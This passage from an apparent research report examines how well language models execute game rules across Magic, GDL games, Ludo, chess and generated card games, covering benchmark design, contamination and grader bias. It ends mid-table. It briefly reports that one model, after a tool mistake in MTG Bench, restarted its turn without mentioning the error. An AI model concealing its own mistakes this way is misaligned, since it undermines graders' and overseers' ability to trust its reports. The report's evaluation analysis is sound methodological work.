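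Astra also worked out how to use one card to avoid much of the game's travel and fatigue. The best human player had found this use too, but earlier models had played the card without finding its full potential. Epoch AI has since banned the card from its standard test. Working out such a use from a card's text takes some understanding of the rules, but the score also depends on planning and note-taking, and a program carries out the moves, so the score doesn't show how often these models would answer a rules question correctly.

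A good test on Magic rulings would include each question several times, with different amounts of help. The table shows four versions and what a model has to do in each.

| What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the card texts | Remember the rules and apply them |
| A search tool for the rules | Choose search terms, recognise the right rules and apply them |
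| The complete rules | Pick out the right rules from a long text and apply them |
| Only the relevant rules | Apply them |

The full Comprehensive Rules probably fit in the prompt of many current models. The rules are 312 pages long, which is about 312,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) at roughly 1,000 tokens per page, and the models that Epoch AI tests can often take around a million. The text of all Magic cards would be far longer, but the prompt only has to include the few cards mentioned in the question.

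Relevant rules can be hard to find by searching. In the question about Blood Moon and Urborg, a model could search for "basic land type" and find rule 305.7, under which Urborg loses its ability. The dependency rule, 613.8, covers continuous effects in general, and the question uses none of its vocabulary. To search for it, the model must already have inferred that the order of the effects may matter. A model that finds only rule 305.7 may apply it correctly and still answer that the Plains can produce black mana.

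Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly with only the card texts, 75% with a search tool, and 90% with only the relevant rules. Searching the rules would then add 15 points, and better search could add up to 15 more. The model would get the remaining 10% wrong despite having every rule it needs. A company that wants a reliable rules assistant would care most about the 75%, since its product would also have to search, while a researcher interested in reasoning would look at the 90% and the remaining mistakes.

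Supplying only the relevant rules still gives the model a hint, because a model that receives rule 613.8 with the question can infer that dependency matters. A tester could reduce this hint by adding a few similar rules that don't apply, such as the one on timestamps for counters. The model would then have to decide which rules govern the case, as a judge does, without having to search 312 pages for them.

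## How well models simulate turns and play whole games

The question about Blood Moon and Urborg covers one moment in a game. To play a whole game, a player must answer hundreds of rules questions correctly in a row, most of them easy, and also choose well among the legal moves. Premise 4 is that a tester can separate skill at following rules from perception and strategy. This is fairly easy when a test covers a single step, but it gets harder as the test becomes more like a real game.

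### Four tasks with exact answers

The study by Świechowski and colleagues comes closest to measuring rule execution alone. The rules of its 35 games are in GDL, the positions are lists of facts instead of pictures, and a simulator computes the correct answers. The four models received the rules without any translation into English and had to reply with the answer only. There were four tasks:

1. Given a position and a move for each player, produce the next position.
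2. Given a position, list every legal move for every player.
3. Starting from the opening position, apply five given moves in order and produce the final position.
4. Starting from the opening position, choose five legal moves and produce the final position. The moves don't have to be good ones.

The researchers used two measures. The Jaccard index compares the set of facts in the model's answer, *A*, with the correct set, *C*:

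*J* = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A* ∪ *C*|

One measure is the number of facts that appear in both the model's answer and the correct answer, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so a perfect answer scores 1. The other measure, exact match, is the share of answers that are perfect. An answer that the simulator can't parse scores zero on both.

A high Jaccard index can be misleading. Suppose a chess position consists of 65 facts, one for each square and one for whose turn it is. An ordinary move changes three of them: the square the piece leaves, the square it reaches, and the turn. A model that ignored the move and copied the old position would share 62 facts with the correct answer, out of 68 distinct facts between them, and would score 0.91. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.973 on chess but got only 15% of the positions exactly right. Since a single wrong fact can spoil the rest of a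 game, exact match is a better measure of whether a model could keep a game going.

| Exact matches, average over 35 games | Next position | All legal moves | Position after five given moves | Five chosen moves and the position after them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 83.9% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 69.1% | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 71.1% | 38.9% | 34.7% |
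| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 14.1% | 13.3% | 9.6% |

These averages don't describe typical GDL games. The researchers started with 86 games and picked those with the largest positions, the biggest changes from one position to the next, the best and worst scores in a trial run, and the widest gaps between models. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no results yet for models from autumn 2026.

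### Why listing moves is harder than making one

In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the correct next position 85% of the time but the complete list of legal moves only 15% of the time. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that listing moves is harder because the model has to find each one separately, whereas a position forms one coherent whole.

Listing the legal moves also takes more work than updating a position. A model that receives a move can copy most of the old position and change a few facts. To list the legal moves, it has to check every square each piece might reach and rule out moves that would expose the player's own king. A single omission makes the list wrong. If a position has 30 legal moves and a model finds each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it finds all 30 only 21% of the time (0.95^30). Gemini's average Jaccard index of 0.783 on this task fits that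 explanation, because it means that most of the moves in its lists were right.

Gemini got 73.4% of the final positions right in five-step simulations. If it had carried out each step as reliably as it does a single step (95.6%), it would have got about 80% right (0.956^5), or slightly more because some games are much easier than others. Part of the gap probably arises because the model has to work out the opening position and keep track of the intermediate ones itself.

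Another part has nothing to do with rules. In a game called battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 30% of the five-step positions right, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash got all of them. Unreadable answers are a better explanation than the one Świechowski and colleagues give, which is that complex interactions amplify early errors. Pro's Jaccard index was also 0.300, so every answer that wasn't perfect scored zero, whereas errors in applying the rules would normally leave some facts correct. The researchers also report that Pro repeatedly broke GDL's syntax in this game despite recognising all the relevant facts. If Pro had matched Flash there, its average over the 35 games would have risen by two points.

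Some of the other mistakes were real failures to apply a rule. Models proposed diagonal moves in battlebrushes, which allows movement in only four directions. The rule for legal moves there requires the squares to be "adjacent", and separate rules define that word, so a model that relies on its everyday meaning goes wrong. Other mistakes would do no harm in play. Two versions of checkers list the white squares in the opening position, but no rule carries them forward, so a simulator drops them after the first move. Models often kept them, and exact match counted the whole position as wrong even though nobody ever moves to a white square. (In one game with missing rules, models also acted as if the rules were there.)

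### Which rules cause trouble

The researchers also described each game by 40 features, such as its number of rules, and calculated each feature's correlation with the models' exact-match scores. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores fall in a perfectly straight line as the feature increases, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

The strongest predictor of failure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was the maximum depth of the rules for the next position (correlation −0.53). Depth is the number of layers of other rules a program has to work through before it can apply a given rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on games with many rules (−0.60). Llama did best on games in which facts are added but never removed (0.71).

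Świechowski and colleagues conclude that each model has its own bottleneck, but the data support this only weakly. With 35 games, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.53 runs from about −0.73 to −0.24, which includes the same model's correlation of −0.49 for the number of rules. Games with deep rules also tend to have many rules, so it is hard to tell which causes the errors. Complicated rules for the next position do seem to make simulation harder for all four models.

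If the depth of a chain of dependencies matters in itself, Magic should be difficult to simulate. For example, whether Ana can cast a black spell depends on the mana her Plains produces, which depends on its land types. Those types depend on whether Urborg still has its ability, which depends on whether Blood Moon is in play.

### A Magic turn without an engine

*MTG Bench*, published on June 11, 2026, tests how well models carry out the rules of Magic itself. The model plays out a turn with a few software tools that let it draw a card from the library, put one on the bottom or shuffle. It has to combine these tools to perform more complicated actions. To scry, for example, a player looks at the top card and may put it on the bottom, so the model draws the card and then returns it to the right place. The model keeps track of everything else itself, including the hand, battlefield and available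 mana.

The developer chose this design because they believed a model able to play Magic well doesn't need a rules engine. They thought an engine would help the worst performers but wouldn't improve the overall quality of the simulation. GPT-5.5 checked whether the turns were legal and gave the scores. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Medium effort | Low effort |
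|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4 | 84.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.3 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.6 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.7 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6 | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.2 | – |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 60.9 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.1 | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 59.7 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8 | 26.6 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ran at high effort, came last with 12.8. No scores for models from autumn 2026 seem to have appeared.

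Even a model that scores 95.4 may not get through a whole game without an illegal turn. If the score means that 95.4% of turns are legal, and errors are independent, the model would play ten legal turns in a row about 62% of the time.

GPT-5.4 nano, a very cheap model, surprisingly ranked above both the larger GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.8. Nano is unlikely to know the rules of Magic better than Opus 4.8 does, and the published examples of errors suggest that handling the tools matters a lot. Opus 4.8 wrongly returned a card to the deck. GPT-5.5 used discover, an ability that exiles cards from the library until a suitable one turns up, and did not put the others back. Claude Fable 5 made a mistake with a tool and tried to restart the turn without mentioning it.

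Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 reported their own errors, but the grader had to find Fable 5's restart without such a report. This difference could distort the scores, because reported errors are easier to find. A tester can avoid the problem by checking the log of tool calls and hiding the model's comments from the grader.

The choice of grader is a bigger weakness. GPT-5.5 graded its own turns and may have approved its own misreadings of the rules. It may also have rejected correct turns by models that applied a rule more accurately. Both errors would favour GPT-5.5, so its five-point lead over Fable 5 is weak evidence that it plays better. The gap of more than 50 points between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is probably too large to come only from GPT-5.5 misreading the same rules as player and grader.

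The developer found models much better at judging whether a turn was legal than at carrying out a legal one. This is plausible because checking what happened is easier than avoiding every possible mistake. But another developer who had tried a similar test disagreed in the discussion of GregorStocks's *I taught LLMs to play Magic*, reporting that a model acting as judge was still often wrong. Neither gave an error rate. A human judge could settle this by regrading a hundred turns, and a second grader from another company would show whether GPT-5.5 favours itself.

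### Illegal moves in Ludo

In Ludo, each player races four pieces round a track. A piece needs a six to enter play and an exact roll to finish. The game is simple enough for a program to check every move, and *LudoBench* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) uses it to test six fairly small or old models. This benchmark is unrelated to the LudoBench of Peper and colleagues, which covers five other board games.

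The benchmark has 480 positions in 12 categories. The model receives the rules, the dice roll and each piece's position as a number, but no list of legal moves. It chooses a piece to move and gives a reason. The program records whether the choice is legal, then replaces any illegal choice with a random legal move.

| Model | Illegal moves | Illegal moves when a piece would overshoot the finish |
|---|---|---|
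| DeepSeek-Chat | under 1% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | under 1% | 0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 4% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39% | 55% |

Qwen-Plus made more than nine-tenths of its illegal moves in positions where the roll would carry a piece past the finish, and almost none elsewhere. It apparently had trouble with that one rule and applied the others reliably. Gemma's errors were spread over most categories. Qwen-Plus had the lower overall error rate, but the two models would need quite different improvements.

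Jain and Kumar call this measure rule compliance, but it is closer to what this report calls rule execution. The neutral version of the test includes no incentive to break a known rule.

Even Qwen 2.5 7B made no illegal moves in three categories in which the player rolls a six. Jain and Kumar infer that simpler decisions are easier for weak models, but the reason may be that nearly every answer is legal. A six lets a player either enter a new piece or move one already on the track, so a model that chose at random would also do well. Illegal-move rates are easier to interpret next to the rate for random choices, which is easy to calculate with only four pieces.

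The study also compares the models' choices with those of a search program that looks a short way ahead. Each of the six models agreed with the program in only 40% to 46% of positions. DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never broke a rule, but they often chose different moves. When they could either capture an opponent's piece or bring one of their own home, DeepSeek always captured, while Haiku usually brought its piece home, as the program did. When deciding whether to bring out a new piece, DeepSeek usually agreed with the program, but Haiku hardly ever did.

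The search program won only 59% of its games against a simple program that looks one move ahead, so some of the disagreements with it may not be mistakes. But the comparison supports premise 4, at least for a game this small. Jain and Kumar could measure legality and strategy separately on the same answers because they withheld the list of legal moves and recorded what each model tried to do.

### Magic with an engine

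mage-bench takes the opposite approach to MTG Bench. Its models play full games inside XMage and choose from a list that contains only cards the player can legally cast and pay for at that moment, so they don't even have to add up their mana. They receive no rules text either. As the developer, GregorStocks, explains, the models learned the rules from the internet during training.

Because illegal moves are impossible under these conditions, the ratings are weak evidence of how well models execute the rules. Suppose two models have equal strategic skill, but one never tries an illegal move and the other tries one in every 20 decisions. On mage-bench, they would each win about half their games. If an illegal attempt lost the game and each game took 40 decisions, the second model would finish only about 13% of its games without forfeiting (0.95^40). Gemini 2.5 Pro's forfeits in backgammon and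 small chess, where the software didn't list the legal moves, show that this difference can decide a match.

A model that misunderstands the rules can still play badly because of it when an engine allows only legal moves. Suppose the model playing Ana's side thinks her Plains still produces black mana under Blood Moon. It keeps a hand full of black spells, the engine never lists casting them as an option, and the model loses without trying anything illegal. The record shows a poor choice of cards to keep, although the cause was a mistake about rule 613.8.

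Models made similar mistakes in real games. One reader of the developer's early logs noticed that they often misremembered what cards cost or did, including their own cards. GregorStocks replied that later improvements had made this less common, though it still happened, especially with cheaper models. The models can look up a card's text, but they have to start the lookup themselves.

mage-bench rates models with the Elo system, which comes from chess. mage-bench's *Scoring* explains that every model starts at 1600 and that each two-player format has its own ratings, alongside a combined one. Before a game, the ratings predict a model's score:

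expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

After the game, each model's rating changes by 32 times the difference between its actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and its expected score. If two models rated 1600 play each other, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. Commander games, which have four players, don't count towards the ratings.

The only ratings that seem to be available come from a snapshot of the second season in Feedbagel's *LLM Benchmark Results*, a machine-written summary. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1747 points, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 1737, GPT-5.3 Codex with 1728 and Gemini 3 Pro with 1722. The formula gives Opus 4.6 an expected score of 51.4% against GPT-5.2. The snapshot covers 214 games and 36 models, so each model had played about 12 games on average if every game had two players, and fewer rated games otherwise. One more win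 or loss could have changed the order at the top, and luck plays a large part in Magic. More games would make the ranking more reliable, but the developer said a game typically cost a dollar or more. The snapshot includes no models from autumn 2026.

To get more information from each game, mage-bench also has Claude Opus review every decision that wasn't forced and flag the bad ones. A minor blunder counts 1, a moderate one 2 and a major one 4. The blunder index is the total divided by the number of turns, so one major blunder in ten turns gives 0.4. This measure doesn't depend so directly on who wins, but here too a model judges its own family, and the project describes the analysis as "pretty unreliable". Because the index measures strategy, a low score wouldn't show that a model knows the rules.

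Even frontier models "play pretty bad Magic", according to mage-bench. A former competitive player who looked at some games in Legacy, a format with very powerful old cards, thought the play too weak for the results to mean much. Some of the weakness may come from the instructions. The developer aims to give no strategic advice, but the prompt he posted includes an instruction to play all playable cards before passing priority. Ben would do badly if he followed that literally, because his Lightning Bolt is most useful when he holds it until Ana has committed a spell to her Giant. The models also receive small personalities, such as a grudge-holder instructed to target whoever hurt it last.

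Researchers who use a game engine can still assess more than the outcome of a game. UC San Diego's *From Chatbots to Dice Rolls* describes a Dungeons & Dragons project in which three models played 27 combat scenarios, with a game engine supplying the maps and resources. The researchers separately assessed whether the models chose correct actions, kept track of resources and stayed in character. Claude 3.5 Haiku did best, with GPT-4 close behind.

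For Magic, a tester could run the same models under three conditions. In the first, XMage lists the legal actions, as it does now. In the second, the models propose actions in their own words, and the engine rejects and records illegal ones and lets the models try again. In the third, the models keep the game state themselves while the engine tracks it out of their view and records the first discrepancy. A model's illegal attempts in the second condition would show how well it judges legality, and the third would also test how well it tracks the game. Its wins in the first would mostly reflect strategy, but also any misunderstandings of the cards.

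### Practice with the rulebook at hand

Unlike mage-bench, EBR-bench, Epoch AI's benchmark on Earthborne Rangers, gives models the game's rulebook. Models play the first five days of the campaign repeatedly and can achieve up to 21 objectives, such as completing missions, in each playthrough. Only the last playthroughs count, so a sensible player uses the earlier ones to experiment and take notes.

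Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gave the first results in July. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert's score of 20. Newer models scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

According to the report, tactics were the main problem. In Earthborne Rangers, players take damage as fatigue, which removes cards from their deck. The day ends when the deck is empty, so avoiding fatigue gives a player more time.

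| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random moves | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The models often pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that cause fatigue. They also didn't experiment much with their decks. Epoch AI counts 32 basic types of deck and thinks the strongest may allow twice the score of the weakest, but some models used only one type in all their practice games.

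These figures don't measure whether the models understood the rules. A model may take too much fatigue because it misread a card, or because it understood the card but chose badly. One version of Epoch AI's test helps a little with this question, because it gave models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. If strategy were their only problem, good advice should have brought them close to the expert. In July, they gained 2 to 3.5 objectives but remained well below 20, which suggested that they also had trouble carrying out a plan.

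That conclusion depended on the guide. Epoch AI later replaced it with a more detailed one that recommends a specific deck and sets out the steps to a high score. This produced a larger improvement, according to a note added to the July report. Some of what looked like poor execution was evidently due to advice that wasn't concrete enough. But even a perfect score with the new guide would be weak evidence that a model understands the rules, because a model following step-by-step instructions has fewer rules to work out for itself.

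How the software manages memory affects the scores about as much as the first guide did. A playthrough produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces older text with a summary. Epoch AI found that, under the same rules, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (almost three objectives) when this happened at 250,000 tokens instead of near the model's limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the same change. An outside audit in July found a bug in the game engine, which Epoch AI fixed in late August.

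The July result no longer describes the best models. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs instead of two, and other frontier models had gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting the card that Epoch AI has since banned, according to a summary on researcher Benjamin Ou's Epoch AI profile page. More recently, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

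Epoch AI's comparison of models with humans may overstate how much the humans learned. It recruited 15 people, 13 of whom completed the experiment, and calculated each person's gain by comparing their last two playthroughs with their first two. For models, it compared a long run with a separate short run in which the model had to score well from the start. People knew that their first games wouldn't count, so they may have tried less hard in them, which would inflate their gains. Epoch AI saw no sign of this in the records of their games.

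Slay the Spire, the card game in which GPT-4o had struggled to judge pairs of cards, shows how much a result can depend on strategy. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports that they win at most 20% at the hardest setting. The harder settings add stronger enemies and other handicaps but leave most of the rules and card texts unchanged, so the lower win rate doesn't mean that the models know the rules less well.

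## Telling reading from recall

The scores so far don't show whether a model worked out its answers or remembered them. Premise 3 requires it to work them out, which is hard to establish for Magic because testers want rulings that anyone can check, and developers collect training data from the same web pages. The more often players have explained a ruling, the more certain its answer is, and the more likely a model is to have read it. Online explanations of dependency often use Blood Moon and Urborg as an example, so the answer "white" is very reliable, but a model could give it without applying rule 613.8.

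### Four things a model may have memorised

| What the model remembers | Example | Conclusion it spoils |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | Rule 613.8 on dependency | The model can find and read a rule in a text |
| Card texts | The wording of Blood Moon | The model read the card text in the question |
| Rulings | An explanation of how Blood Moon affects Urborg | The model can derive the answer from the rules |
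| Test items | The test question with its answer | The model would do as well on other questions |

It is fine for a judge to know the rules by heart, and a model that does can still show that it applies them. Memorized rules are a problem only when a researcher wants to know whether a model reads the text it receives, which is why LudoBench's runs without a rulebook are useful. Remembering a card's text matters little if the question also includes it, unless the wording has changed, as it did for Dragon Engine. Remembered rulings are harder to deal with, because a test question is often a published ruling with different player names.

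Remembered test items spoil every conclusion, including the one a shop needs before it lets a chatbot settle disputes. The shop doesn't mind if the chatbot recalls rulings, but its customers won't ask the questions in the test. Let *c* be the share of items a model has memorised and *a* its accuracy on the rest. If it gets every memorised item right, then:

score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

A model with a true accuracy of 70% that has memorised 30% of the items scores 79%, so it would rank above a model with a true accuracy of 75% that has memorised nothing.

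### Private cards

The most direct remedy is to keep the test material secret. Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) did this in *Cards Against Contamination* with TCG-Bench, which uses a new two-player card game in the style of Magic. They published the engine and a practice set of cards but kept secret the 30 cards they use for scoring. If those cards leak, the researchers can write new ones without changing the engine.

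The card descriptions are hard to keep secret during the test because they are in the prompt, which goes to the company when it runs the model on its own servers. *Cards Against Contamination* concedes that "immunity is not provable". In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a study that used invented language rules, ChatGPT appeared to recall fragments of at least one rule weeks after a pilot. It may have drawn on notes that ChatGPT can carry between conversations rather than on training data, but the later answers would be suspect either way.

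Private cards also make scores harder to check and compare. Outsiders can't inspect the cards for mistakes. The two existing sets also differ in difficulty, although Alrashed and colleagues expect scores to stay comparable when they replace the cards. Against the same opponent, Qwen3-235B won about 33% of its games with the private cards and 19% with the public ones. After a replacement, the researchers would have to retest some older models to measure how much the difficulty had changed.

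To measure the effect of contamination, researchers trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 2,000 records of simulated games mixed with 8,000 ordinary training examples. Its win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 16% to 30%. The researchers treat this as evidence that contamination inflates scores, but the model can't have seen many of its test games in advance. A typical game lasts about 12 turns with three or four legal moves in each, which allows more than a million possible sequences of moves, even before accounting for shuffling. We would say that a person who improved after studying 2,000 games had learned the game, and the same explanation fits the model.

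Training may also have taught SmolLM3-3B to write moves in the right format, which could account for most of its gain. TCG-Bench accepts a move only if it appears between prescribed markers, and otherwise plays a random legal move. When the researchers read the answers more leniently, Qwen3-235B's win rate against a weaker opponent rose from about 20% to about 33% without any training. SmolLM3-3B's gain is about the same size.

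Two further experiments would help to separate these explanations. Training one copy of the model on records with the right format but random moves would show the effect of format alone. Another copy could train on games with the public cards and then play with the private ones. Any gain beyond the effect of format would then come from general skill at the game, since that copy would not have trained on the private cards. But even when practice with the cards produces legitimate learning, it makes the test useless for measuring how a model handles unfamiliar cards.

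### Renamed games

An easier remedy is to keep the rules and change the names. Świechowski and colleagues did this in three ways, replacing the names in GDL descriptions with numbered placeholders ("term1", "term2"), everyday nouns such as "chair" and "forest", or random strings of five to eight characters. The models then had to work out the position after five given moves. The table shows how often they got it exactly right, averaged over 35 games.

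| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Everyday nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild. That fits Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still got more than half of the positions right under every disguise, but not GPT-OSS, which lost at least three quarters of its score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between the original names and the placeholders grew with the length of the simulation, from 9 percentage points after one move to 18 after ten.

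Everyday nouns hurt all four models' performance most, probably because the words' usual meanings interfere with the rules. For example, "forest" might now mean a captured piece. The placeholders have no usual meanings, but they are easy to mix up because they look alike.

The drop in scores is a poor measure of recall. Part of it may come from models no longer recognising a familiar game, but good names also help a reader who has never seen the game. The scores with random names are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64% of the positions right, which it can't have done by matching names.

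It might still have recognised some games from their structure. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested this with disguised versions of tic-tac-toe. In one, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a 3×3 grid in which every line adds up to 15, so this is tic-tac-toe without a board. Another version adds 5 to every number and makes the winning total 30.

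Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in 92% of its reasoning summaries for the version with a total of 15, and in 26% for the version with a total of 30. It may have recognised the game more often, because a model can recognise a game without mentioning it. But it made the best possible move 99% of the time in the version where it seldom named tic-tac-toe, so remembered tic-tac-toe positions probably don't explain its play. Two other models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS 120B, played noticeably worse in that version.

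Renaming Magic cards would mostly prevent recall triggered by their names. A tester could call Blood Moon "Card 7", much as Bateni and colleagues did with Slay the Spire. But the card would still turn nonbasic lands into Mountains, which few other cards do, so a model might recognize it anyway. A tester who also disguised the word "Mountain" would have to rewrite every rule that mentions land types.

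### Questions from after the cutoff

New Magic sets provide new questions several times a year, such as those in the Ninja Turtles quiz, *A Rules Quiz for Magic*. A model whose training data ends before the questions appear can't have memorised them, but it may still know most of what it needs to answer them.

One question is whether Leader's Talent, a Class (an enchantment that gains levels), drops in level if an opponent removes its counters. It doesn't, because a level is not a counter (rule 716.2b). Class cards have existed since 2021, so a model could answer this from training data about older Class cards.

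In another question, Anna attacks Nina and then uses the new sneak ability to replace her attacker with Michelangelo. Nina has meanwhile untapped a creature that makes opponents pay to attack her. Anna doesn't have to pay, because that cost applies only when a player declares attackers. Michelangelo has to attack Nina, because a creature that arrives through sneak attacks the same player as the creature it replaced. Only the rule for sneak is new, and an older ability, ninjutsu, already worked the same way in this respect, so a model could guess correctly by analogy.

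Wizards of the Coast previews cards before a set comes out, so a tester should compare the model's cutoff with the first preview, not the release date. Developers may also use data from after the cutoff in later stages of training. *DraftFM* (2026), a study of how players choose cards when building decks, gives an example of a test that fails this check. The test evaluated a language model on a set that had come out years before the model's cutoff, so the model's training data might have included players' advice about the set.

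Web search makes the cutoff almost irrelevant. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage:

- The search results reveal the name of the benchmark or the identifiers of its questions.
- A page contains the material from which someone wrote the question.
- A page contains both the question and its answer.

The judge quizzes are at the most serious level because each answer appears directly below its question. If a tester blocked those pages, the model could still find the publisher's release notes, which often cover the same situations. To measure how well a model searches the rules, a tester could give it an offline copy of the Comprehensive Rules and no other source.

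A model that has read only about the old set of questions may score lower on the new set because it can't rely on memory or because the new questions are harder. Comparing it with a second model that has a later training cutoff and has read about both sets helps correct for the difference in difficulty.

| | Old set | New set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Model B | 92% | 90% | 2 points |

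The new questions seem to be about 2 points harder, so the other 10 points of model A's drop probably reflect missing knowledge of the new set. This assumes that model B isn't better at hard questions. A tester would need about 165 questions in each set to distinguish a 10-point effect from chance, or fewer if both models tend to miss the same ones, so a single judge quiz is much too small.

### Familiar rules in unfamiliar positions

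A tester can also keep a well-known game and change the situations. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in three kinds of chess position, with 500 positions of each kind. The table shows how often two of the models proposed an illegal move at their lowest reasoning settings.

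| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Common in master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After ten random moves by each side | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules of chess are the same in all three, so a model that reliably applied them should do about equally well in each. Part of the increase may have other causes. Random placement can leave the player in check, for example, which makes most ordinary moves illegal. Pleiss and colleagues also counted badly written moves as illegal, and these made up 14.4% of all Opus's answers. Even if all of them had occurred in the random positions, Opus would still have broken the rules of chess in 29% of those positions.

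The result mainly concerns models that answer with little or no reasoning. GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves when it had more time to reason, although it still did worst in the random positions. Testers who want to measure what a model can work out should let it reason and be cautious about questions that resemble well-known situations.

In Magic, a tester could create unfamiliar situations by choosing cards at random. Few random combinations appear in published rulings, so a judge or an engine would have to supply the answers, and many of the cards wouldn't interact in interesting ways.

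### Obscure and newly invented games

A model that has never encountered a game has to rely on the rulebook. Epoch AI came closer to this by choosing the little-known Earthborne Rangers, but even an obscure game may have reviews, videos and forum discussions. In *OmniGameArena* (2026), researchers checked for prior knowledge by showing a model screenshots and asking it to name each game and explain how it works. The model recognised many of the games in older benchmarks and could describe their mechanics, but it knew far less about the 12 games the researchers had built themselves. With a board game, a tester could ask the model for the rules before supplying them.

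The Scientific American article *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposed a test of this kind, called the Gardner test after Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical games for the magazine. An AI system would receive the rules of a game in ordinary English only when play begins, and would have to play without human help. It would fail if it broke a single rule.

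Withholding the rules until the start doesn't help if the model already knows them, and people have written for decades about the suggested games, which include Connect Four, Hex and games from Gardner's own columns. The difficulty of meeting the pass mark also depends heavily on the length of the test. A model that breaks a rule at random once in 1,000 moves has a 98% chance of completing 20 moves without a mistake, but only a 61% chance of completing 500.

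Games produced by a program avoid the problem of familiar rules. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator for two-player card games with betting. One of its games uses eight cards and includes paying to look at an opponent's card, a simultaneous choice between "Press", "Hold" and "Bluff", and a penalty for each King. The researchers chose 50 games and had 12 models play more than 40,000 matches. The models had the rulebook in the prompt and received a list of legal actions at each turn.

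In 24 of the games, the best action could be calculated exactly, and GPT-6 Astra chose an optimal action about 99% of the time. It picked from a list of legal actions, which kept it from breaking rules, so this result doesn't measure rule execution. But it could hardly have played so well without understanding what the actions did and how the game scored hands, and it can't have learned either from earlier discussions of these games. This is some of the strongest evidence that current models can work from a new rulebook, though the rulebooks are short compared with Magic's.

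Shadarevian and colleagues note that models can't have memorised solutions to new games but can still apply general strategic knowledge to them. For example, someone who knows poker has an advantage in any betting game. The researchers found no sign that the stronger models led because they knew poker, since their lead was no smaller in games less like it.

New games lack the thousands of players who find mistakes in Magic's rules. An audit found that 34 of the 50 rulebooks left out or misstated a detail, such as whether an auction winner swaps a random card. Correcting the text changed few decisions, but such a flaw could easily invalidate a rules question.

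Shadarevian and colleagues reduced the work by having another model rebuild each game from its rulebook and comparing the result with the original engine, so that people only had to look at the discrepancies. To test this method, they planted rule changes in the engines of ten games. The comparison caught 66 of the 68 changes that affected play and flagged none of the harmless ones.

### Edited rulebooks

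Testers can change a known game instead of inventing one. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) recommends this partly because designing every game from scratch takes a lot of work. To test rule comprehension, testers should choose a change that makes answers remembered from the original game wrong.

The layers example can illustrate the idea, though no one seems to have published such a test for Magic. The test would swap sublayers 7b and 7c in the rulebook, so that increases apply before effects that set power and toughness. The counter and Giant Growth would first make the Bears 6/6, and Turn would then make them 0/1, so a model that answers 4/5 has ignored the edit.

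The original question needs adjusting because people who have never heard of layers also tend to answer 0/1. If Ben casts Turn first and Ana casts Giant Growth after Turn has taken effect, the three likely ways of answering lead to different results.

| How the model answers | Size of the Bears |
|---|---|
| Uses the real rules from memory | 4/5 |
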